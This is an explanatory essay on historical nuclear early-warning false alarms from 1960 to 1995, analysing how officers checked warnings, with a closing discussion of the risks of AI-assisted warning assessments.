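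Only four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980, and there had never been a missile attack conference. Real objects triggered two of the four. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have called a higher-level conference. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

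This was a confident error, and a second source helped to expose it. Waiting for the predicted impact is also a reliable check, but it comes too late to protect anyone. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "high confidence in the system" with only four or five minutes left. The phrase probably meant that the equipment was working, since later NORAD reports gave confidence in the system separately from the threat assessment.

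The alarm of 15 March 1980 involved four real submarine missiles, which Soviet forces launched from the Kuril Islands as part of their training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) noted that launches from there were not unusual, but that the projected "fan" of one missile's track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Even if satellites and radars had agreed perfectly about the launch, officers would still have needed to know where the missiles were going to tell whether it was an attack.

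### The moon, October 1960

The first BMEWS site, at Thule in Greenland, began limited operation on 1 October 1960. Four days later it picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest level at the time. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, NORAD staff treated the alarm as false because the system had not predicted any impacts.

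The radars at Thule projected two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile would climb through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would use its course and speed to estimate where it would land. The system reported the moon in the lower fan first and in the upper fan 20 minutes later. A missile 3,000 km away and climbing at 3 km per second would pass from one fan to the other in about a minute. This difference in timing would have made a good structural check, though Ray does not say that anyone used it to reject the alarm.

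In a more dramatic version of the story, the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Wright (2015) repeats the figure in *The Moon and Nuclear War* without giving a source, and acknowledges that some accounts describe calm and others near panic. Ray gives the alarm level but no probability. The 99.9 per cent figure may be a later interpretation of level five, and it is too poorly supported to use as an example of machine confidence.

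The evidence about how the officers reacted is not much better. Time magazine described a television drama, based on real events, in which more than a hundred objects appeared on the screens and officers thought of advising Washington to retaliate. Ray was writing for the command that ran the radars, which had an interest in looking calm. In both versions the computers predicted no points of impact, so this is the best-supported part of the story.

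Maintenance equipment and vehicles near the antennas later caused false reports at BMEWS sites, but in only one fan, and NORAD again did not overreact. Satellites and their fragments crossed both fans, as a missile would, so comparing the fans could not rule them out. They kept causing unnecessary alarms until engineers modified the system in July 1961.

### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the familiar account that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls this account a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated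 data somehow reached the live display.

The U.S. Space Force says that the test was supposed to use an off-line backup system. After four months of investigation, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The simulation's designers meant it to look like an attack, so a check on the warning's appearance was unlikely to expose it. In fault detection terms, the error had the form Cd, because NORAD's display showed what a healthy system would have shown during a real attack. Wright notes that the warning appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. But this agreement was weak evidence of an attack, because NORAD's computer had sent the same false data to the other three.

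In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches to match the display, and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles.

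Brown says that the officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. By then, at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the President's airborne command post, without the President. Wright adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown gave his account in the same month, but he also meant it to reassure.

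Although the new precautions had made test data easier to recognise, it entered the live system twice more the following March. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that a computer processed a simulated target as real on 5 March, and that an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly on 6 March after receiving a wrong instruction. Everyone involved on 6 March had known about the test for 72 hours and recognised the problem at once. No forces reacted on either day.

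### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a chip in the device that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, says that the fault first appeared on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the alternate centre's display briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began an investigation. (Random 2s cannot fully explain the 9,000.)

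The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong, for three reasons:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The display did not follow any logical pattern or sequence that a missile launch would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

The lack of sensor data was a second-source check, as in November. The other two were structural checks, because the officers could apply them using only the false messages. Two hundred missiles appeared on SAC's display and vanished a few minutes later, which violated the same kind of expectation as the flickering vehicles in the experiments on street video. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 land-based missiles that had already landed, though that many nuclear explosions would almost certainly have been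 noticed. SAC's display had first shown land-based missiles less than ten minutes earlier, whereas BMEWS usually gave at least 15 minutes' warning.

Another clue was that the false counts recorded that night (2, 200, 2,020 and 220) consisted entirely of 2s and 0s, which is true of only eight of the 9,000 four-digit numbers. Hart and Goldwater do not list this pattern among the officers' reasons, and it is much easier to notice after learning about the chip.

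The three alarms differed in how far the false data resembled an attack:

| | October 1960 | November 1979 | June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Radar echoes from the moon | Simulated attack data | Faulty chip |
| What the false data looked like | A threat with no predicted impacts | A realistic mass attack | Numbers that changed at random |
| Value of structural checks | High, because missiles have to land somewhere | Low, because the simulation resembled an attack | High, because the numbers made no sense together |
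| Second source | No other BMEWS site yet | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Satellites and radars showed no attack |

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alarm from several official accounts. Many of the times come from Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a talking paper written at NORAD. The table uses Eastern Daylight Time.

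| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 after 18 seconds |
| 02:27 | SAC orders its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | By about this time SAC's display has cleared, and crews receive orders to stop their engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
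| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference, and soon its display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
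| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Some of the sequence is uncertain. Hart and Goldwater say that SAC telephoned NORAD as soon as the missiles appeared and was told that NORAD had no sign of them, but Podvig found no such call in the other accounts. The order to stop the engines does not appear in Brown's memorandum, and Podvig infers its time from Budura's paper. The sources agree that the alarm took about half an hour to resolve, roughly as long as a land-based missile would have needed to reach the United States.

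A well-known story about Brzezinski may also belong to this night. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, but the hour and the sudden jump in numbers fit 3 June 1980 well. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story in a book published in 1996, so his account is poor evidence for what any particular display showed.

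### Why the alerts continued

SAC had a reason to act before it knew whether the warning was true. Bombers on the ground had only a few minutes to escape a submarine attack. Starting their engines took little effort and was easy to reverse, like slowing a car for an implausible obstacle. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, SAC took these precautions even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

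That explains why the engines were started, but not why the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation much too generous and asks why nobody ended the incident earlier. But the conference also triggered its own precautions, including the launch from the Pacific Command, which put another aircraft in the air for several hours.

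One likely cause of the delay was that NORAD could not see the false data, because its own display received information by another route. In August, Brown sent Carter another memorandum, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), which says that NORAD's crew could not inspect what they were transmitting and assumed that the other command posts saw the same data. NORAD could report that its sensors had detected no missiles, but it couldn't explain the ones on SAC's screen. Officers elsewhere may have found it hard to dismiss a warning that NORAD's crew, the people best qualified to judge it, had never seen.

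The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to find the cause by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. Engineers had added a software trap to catch the false data, but it didn't work. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD rejected the data in under four minutes, and the missile display conference ended soon afterwards, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

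Podvig finds this hard to justify, because everyone now knew that the system produced false messages. According to Budura's times, the false numbers kept appearing until about three minutes before SAC stood down, so SAC may have been waiting for its display to clear. If so, the officers had correctly rejected the data but still let it determine how long the alert lasted.

### Two readings of the record

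Hart and Goldwater conclude that "the total system worked properly" in June because people recognised the machine's error and prevented any irreversible action. They deny that the United States came close to nuclear war. In November 1979, Brown had similarly told Carter that the warning system was fundamentally sound. In June he still trusted the human safeguards, but wrote that the new failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious.

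Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the National Security Archive's summary that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the alarms were signs of deeper faults in the design of the command system. He also thinks the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 show that such a coincidence was possible. If Soviet forces had launched those missiles at 02:30 on 3 June, the satellites would have detected real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason for rejecting the data. The senseless numbers and the disagreement between the command posts would still have given them reasons to doubt it.

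Podvig's doubts are about the people who respond to warnings. The officers had direct sensor data that showed no attack, yet gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists required them to respond to it. Podvig thinks a convincing assessment from an AI system would be harder still to dismiss if even NORAD did not know how the system had produced it. The comparison is speculative, but the November 1979 alarm supports part of it, because officers could not immediately recognise that a realistic picture of an attack was false.

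The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The officers judged the data correctly each time, and nobody moved towards launching a nuclear weapon. But Hart and Goldwater's evidence covers only favourable conditions, with working sensors and no confusing launches. It supports their claim about those nights better than it supports a general trust in human judgement.

### If a real attack had followed

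Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had correctly decided that the data was false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. The officers might have missed or doubted a true warning while they were looking for the source of the error.

All three of the officers' reasons could have become less reliable if an enemy had put false data into the system during a real attack. The false data could have made the display illogical and the command posts' numbers disagree. The satellites and radars should still have detected the attack, but submarine missiles could soon have destroyed many of the ground radars and command posts. An officer who had learned to treat strange numbers as a sign of a computer fault might then have lost several of the few minutes available.

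A checklist helps under pressure, but Hart and Goldwater doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. They asked whether training gave officers the right balance between following the list and using their judgement. Podvig points out that their concern also has a drawback. Officers who expect an enemy to send confusing data may become less willing to dismiss a false alarm, because the confusion could be part of an attack.

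Repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real one. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this.

### The changes after June 1980

NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software while engineers worked on the main system. In his August memorandum, Brown blamed the June alarms on the faulty circuit, on inadequate error checks and on NORAD's inability to see its own messages. He thought fixing any one of these beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alarms. Replacing the chip was not enough, because the system contained 552 circuit boards of similar design.

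The error checks would have been flawed even with a better chip, because computers removed them from messages and added them back as the messages moved through the system. A message that was already corrupt when a computer added a new check would pass that check.

Simple checks could also miss errors that occurred together. For example, a single parity bit records whether a message contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the usual binary codes, changing a 0 to a 2 alters one bit, so the check would catch one false 2 but not a pair of them. Brown therefore wanted to install cyclic redundancy codes. The sender performs a kind of division on the whole message and attaches the remainder, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. With a 16-bit remainder, only about one in 65,000 randomly corrupted messages would pass.

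Such a code detects only changes made to a message in transit, so it would not have stopped the simulated attack of November 1979 if the computers had transmitted it accurately. To address that problem, NORAD built a separate test facility, which began limited operation in September 1980. NORAD had requested a separate test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

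Other changes made the second-source check easier to use:

- NORAD's staff received a display of their outgoing messages and an alarm that went off whenever the system sent an attack warning.
- Routine line checks no longer used the format of an attack warning.
- The command posts kept a voice line open so that they could quickly identify false displays.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

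The new rule for SAC would probably have kept the engines off on 3 June. It could also delay the response to a real attack if the direct data arrived late or not at all, which may be why Hart and Goldwater describe it as an interim change that applied only under most conditions.

In 1981 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, judged that the changes should prevent alarms like those of November 1979 and June 1980. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that the warning system still used incompatible computers. Brown had already warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems cited by the National Security Archive, wrote in the 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alert measures.

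## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alert of 1995

The American officers who received false warnings in 1979 and 1980 could check the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, against the faulty display. In September 1983 a Soviet officer had a harder problem, because the false warning came from the satellites. He doubted it partly because the reported attack was too small. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a single rocket, which worried them because a surprise attack might begin with one missile.

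### Five launches that never happened

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites, and a red screen showed the word "launch". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The system rated the alert's reliability "highest". It then reported four more launches and changed the warning from "launch" to "missile strike". A target had to pass 28 or 29 checkpoints before the system would report it.

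The United States had launched nothing. The Oko ("eye") satellites viewed the edge of the Earth from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The designers also expected this angle to prevent false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would have to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared light.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that when the alarm went off, the satellite on watch would have been in a straight line with Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, and the sun behind it. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox, high clouds over the base could have reflected it like mirrors directly into the satellite's sensors, with little air above them to weaken the light. As different clouds caught the sun, the system would have reported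 one launch after another.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess because they inferred the clouds from the geometry. Two later events support it. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The following year, the Soviet Union stationed a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the American missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection was unlikely to look like a launch from both directions at once.

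If the explanation is right, the five reported launches came from one error, although they looked like separate pieces of evidence. The checkpoints may have had the same weakness. Petrov did not say what they tested, but if they all examined the same infrared signal, a reflection that looked enough like a missile to pass one could well have passed the rest. His crew also checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

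### Petrov's reasons

Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a false alarm. In later interviews he gave several reasons, which are different kinds of evidence.

- **Too few missiles.** His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." This is a structural check, based on a belief about how an enemy would behave.
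- **No confirmation.** Other operators told him that they had registered no missiles. This is a second-source check.
- **A new system.** The satellites had entered service only in December 1982, and people knew that the system produced false alarms. This made an error more likely before he considered anything about the alert itself.
- **An alert that seemed too clear.** Petrov doubted that a target could have passed every checkpoint under those conditions.

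The second source was only partly independent. The BBC describes the other observers as satellite radar operators, while Podvig says the crew looked for the launches in pictures the satellites sent down. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that each satellite carried several smaller telescopes, which gave operators a wide view in infrared and probably visible light. A person looking at those pictures could avoid a software error, but a fault in the whole satellite could have affected both the pictures and the computer's warning. Under the rules, Petrov also had to base his decision on the computer.

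Petrov had good reason to distrust the system. Only seven of its first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, had worked for more than 100 days. The website Russia Matters describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the system's programs. He probably knew its faults better than an ordinary duty officer.

The clarity of the alert was Petrov's weakest reason for doubting it. A real attack should also produce a clear alert, so clarity suggests an error only if real launches usually look less clear than this one. Petrov may have known that they do from his work on the software. If he did not, he was treating good evidence of an attack as evidence against it.

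Chatham House describes him as trusting his "gut feeling", and he may have put some of his reasons into words only afterwards. Thirty years later he told the BBC he had never been sure and thought the odds had been 50-50. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

### How much five missiles can prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. Here it is the chance of seeing five or fewer missiles in a real attack, divided by the chance of seeing five or fewer in a false alarm. Multiplying the earlier odds of an attack by this ratio gives the new odds.

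The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would open with five or fewer missiles, and that half of all false alarms show five or fewer. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01/0.5, or 1/50. If an attack and a false alarm seemed equally likely before anyone counted the missiles, the count lowers the odds of an attack from 1:1 to 1:50, a chance of about 2 per cent.

The argument gets weaker as small first strikes become more plausible:

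| Share of real attacks that open with five missiles or fewer | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, if 50% before counting | Chance of attack, if 10% before counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/50 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1/5 | 17% | 2% |
| 25% | 1/2 | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, small attacks are as common as small false alarms, so the count doesn't help to tell them apart. An enemy might well begin with a few missiles, for instance to kill the leadership or blind the radars before the main attack. Petrov's rule therefore depended on good intelligence about American plans.

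The first minute of a massive attack might show only a few launches, so a count of five becomes more reassuring if it stays at five. According to Podvig's history of the system, the Soviet military required the satellites to detect a large attack but not isolated launches. A report of five missiles was therefore outside the task they were built for, which is another reason to doubt it.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what false alarms look like. A few bright clouds produce a few false launch reports, but the simulated attack that appeared on American displays in November 1979 included more than 200 missiles. Forden suggests that if the sunlight in 1983 had produced hundreds of reports, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. Petrov's check on the number of missiles would not have caught that error.

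The same calculation can include the missing confirmation. Suppose the other observers would see nothing in 20 per cent of real attacks and 90 per cent of false alarms. Their silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 1/50 × 2/9, or 1/225, which lowers the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

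Petrov remembered the odds as 50-50 after he had considered everything. To reach that figure using the example's ratios, he would have had to start out thinking an attack was 225 times as likely as a false alarm. More plausibly, he gave his reasons much less weight than the example does. He seems to have rejected the alert without being convinced that it was false, knowing that nobody could correct him if he was wrong.

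### Whether the alarm could have started a war

Podvig thinks that the computers automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed. Forden and colleagues also consider an automatic report possible, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. In the popular story, which the BBC repeats, Petrov instead prevented a nuclear war by withholding the warning from his superiors.

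On his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig praises Petrov's decision but argues that the alarm would not have led to a launch. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error.

Even if all three had believed the alarm, Soviet procedure required several more steps before a launch. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to hold a conference call and send a preliminary command, which switched on the channels for such an order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had chosen to wait because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack for retaliation.

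Earlier false alarms fit this account. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a computer treated practice data about an American missile as real. No one started the launch procedure in response to either alarm.

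Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, thought instead that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. In his opinion, relations with the United States were so bad in 1983 that the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to respond very quickly.

Podvig has the better evidence about procedure, but the procedure could not guarantee what frightened leaders would do. He acknowledges that it technically allowed them to launch on a warning alone, and that almost everything known about Soviet false alarms comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Still, there is no sign that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. The ground radars would have been a much more independent check. They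 could detect warheads up to about 15 minutes before impact, so if they had detected nothing, that would have been evidence against the alarm well before a missile from Montana could arrive.

### One rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any launched from the site before and climbed to about 1,500 km. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it.

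This time the sensor correctly detected a rocket, but the warning system misclassified it as a weapon. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) explains that one stage stopped firing at about the height and speed expected of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket then coasted into the main corridor that missiles from North Dakota would take to Moscow.

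Russian planners thought an American attack might begin with one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would blind their radars before the other missiles appeared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that this fear may have been one reason the general on duty sent the alert to the highest level.

A small number of missiles therefore meant something different in 1995 from what it had meant to Petrov. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all attacks would open with a single high missile from the northern seas, and that one false alarm in 100 looks like that. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.01, so seeing the rocket would multiply the odds of an attack by 50. In the earlier example, Petrov's five missiles divided the odds by 50. The difference comes entirely from the assumptions about how an attack would begin and what false alarms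 look like.

The risk of war was also lower in 1995. If the odds of an attack that morning were one in a million before the sighting, multiplying them by 50 gives only one in 20,000. In a crisis with starting odds of one in 100, the same sighting would raise the chance of an attack to about one in three.

Other evidence soon pointed towards a harmless rocket. Forden is confident that the Russian satellites showed no massive launch from the American missile fields, which they were watching at the time. This evidence was weaker in the first few minutes, because the main attack would have come after the blinding explosion, but it became stronger as time passed and no other missiles appeared.

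The rocket's path was the best check. Once a rocket's engines stop, gravity determines almost all of its remaining flight, so radar operators can use its track to calculate where it will land. This one was heading north towards the island of Spitsbergen. The landing point alone could not rule out an explosion on the way, but a rocket that stayed far from Russia could not blind the radars there.

The simplest check would have been to look up the planned launch. Norway had announced it in advance, but the message probably never reached the radar operators. With the announcement, they could have identified the rocket, whereas another satellite or radar could only have confirmed that it existed. The Norwegians later changed how they gave notice. When they launched another research rocket in January 1999, Russian sensors detected it and confirmed that it was no threat (Jamestown Foundation, 1999).

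### The dispute over the briefcase

The day after the alert, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects the president to the military leadership and can send the preliminary command. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts of the alert. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote that a nuclear war almost started and that he believed Yeltsin's officers had advised Yeltsin to launch.

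Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agreed that the alert activated the briefcase but wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. Podvig doubts that it reached Yeltsin. He has found no disinterested source who knows the system and confirms that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. When asked to rate the danger, he gave it 3 out of 10.

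Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had damaged the army's reputation, and the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that the rocket was a convenient reminder of Russia's nuclear power. The units that ran the warning system also had reason to look important, because another branch of the military wanted to take over parts of it. But the military also had reason to sound calm. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005) notes that officials never disclosed the details and insisted that the system had worked properly.

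In an early report, the Russian news agency Interfax announced that missile defences had shot the rocket down. The claim would have failed a plausibility check, because Russia had no such defences in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

In the best-supported version of events, the radar detected the rocket, the warning system almost certainly raised an alarm, and the information seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. No account describes anyone sending the preliminary command. Yeltsin's statement is the main evidence for a more dangerous version, and it is not strong enough to establish that he considered a nuclear launch.

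### What the warning record can show

No missile attack came, so the alarms of 1960 to 1995 do not show how often officers would recognize a real one. Every warning that officers rejected was false. An officer who rejected all warnings without looking at them would have had the same perfect record, but would also have rejected a warning of a real attack.

The cases are also few and not a random sample. Petrov's case became public only in the 1990s, and other Soviet alarms may still be secret. American authorities stopped publishing their false alarm counts in the mid-1980s. A false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it, so the record was always likely to consist of errors that people caught in time.

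Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) show in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the absence of such a war is weak evidence that the risk is low. They assume that warning systems and procedures stayed broadly the same from 1975 to 2012. If the yearly chance of a war by mistake was p, the chance of avoiding one for those 37 years was (1 − p)³⁷, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.08. The record is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk as high as 8 per cent a year. Another 14 years without such a war lowers that limit only to about 6 per cent.

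Barrett and colleagues' model gives an average risk of about 2 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. They advise readers to put less weight on particular values than on ranges and trends, because many of the inputs are assumptions, including the chance that leaders would launch after a false alarm reached them. In an appendix, they treat 1995 as the only false alarm that reached leaders, and 1983 as a less serious one that did not.

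The estimate starts from the assumption that every chance of a launch from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After n false alarms that reached the leaders without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). Counting 1995 makes n equal to 1, so the estimate is one in three. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, n is 0 and the estimate rises to one in two. Treating 1995 as less dangerous therefore makes the leaders look less reliable, because it removes the only counted case in which they received a false alarm and did not launch. It would also make alarms that reach the leaders look rarer, which lowers the overall risk. Because one disputed case changes the estimate this much, it is very weak evidence of how real leaders would act.

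Another problem is that most known alarms occurred in calm conditions. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States normally requires agreement between satellites and radar before it takes a warning seriously, but that one type of sensor could be enough in a crisis. Blair's research suggests that this is because NORAD gave intelligence about the enemy's intentions as much weight as the satellites or the radars, and two positive indications out of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from either type of sensor could be enough. NORAD was even prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

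The change could make false warnings far more common. Suppose the satellites and the radars each have a 1 per cent chance of producing a false warning during a crisis, and their errors are independent. If the command requires warnings from both at once, the chance of a false warning is at most one in 10,000. If it accepts a warning from either, the chance is about one in 50, or 200 times as high.

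Russian procedures may loosen in a similar way, though with stricter criteria for warnings based on radar alone. In Barrett and colleagues' main model, crises occupy well under 1 per cent of the time but account for about half of the total risk. The safeguards that worked in 1983 and 1995 may therefore be weakest during crises, when they matter most. Petrov's belief that a war would follow a long period of growing conflict also gave him a reason to doubt the alarm, but it would not do so in a severe crisis.

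### AI in nuclear warning

Russia's published policy now gives warning data a larger role than Soviet procedure did. A 2020 document allows the use of nuclear weapons after "reliable data" about a ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig wrote in February 2025 that this clearly makes a launch on warning possible. He suspects the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic practice of waiting for explosions has not changed.

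Officials have tried to limit the role of AI by keeping the final decision with people. As US secretary of state, Antony Blinken said that AI should not be "in the loop or making the decisions" about using nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (November 2023), Podvig objected that such a rule does not go far enough. People already base these decisions on information that computers have processed, and he was not sure that using AI for some of this processing would make a fundamental difference.

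The designers of the Soviet satellites that raised the 1983 alarm took pride in having computers assess the data instead of people. Their program was not AI in the modern sense, but Petrov still had to decide whether to believe a confident answer that he could not fully check. Podvig argues that the assumptions behind the procedures matter more than the technology. If a country assumes that an attack could come at any minute, its checklists and its officers' judgement will reflect that assumption. He thought a checklist that let the American officers say they did not trust the machine might have helped them in 1980.

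In 2025 Podvig added that the poor reputation of the Soviet warning system had helped operators dismiss its errors. A more reliable system, with or without AI, would give them less reason to doubt it, and its rare false alarms could be harder to reject. If an AI system learned what an attack looks like from military simulations, its false alarms might also have the expected size and timing, and a check like Petrov's would miss them. Officers would then depend mainly on a second source, and they would lose it if the AI combined all the sensor data into one assessment and nobody could see the original readings.
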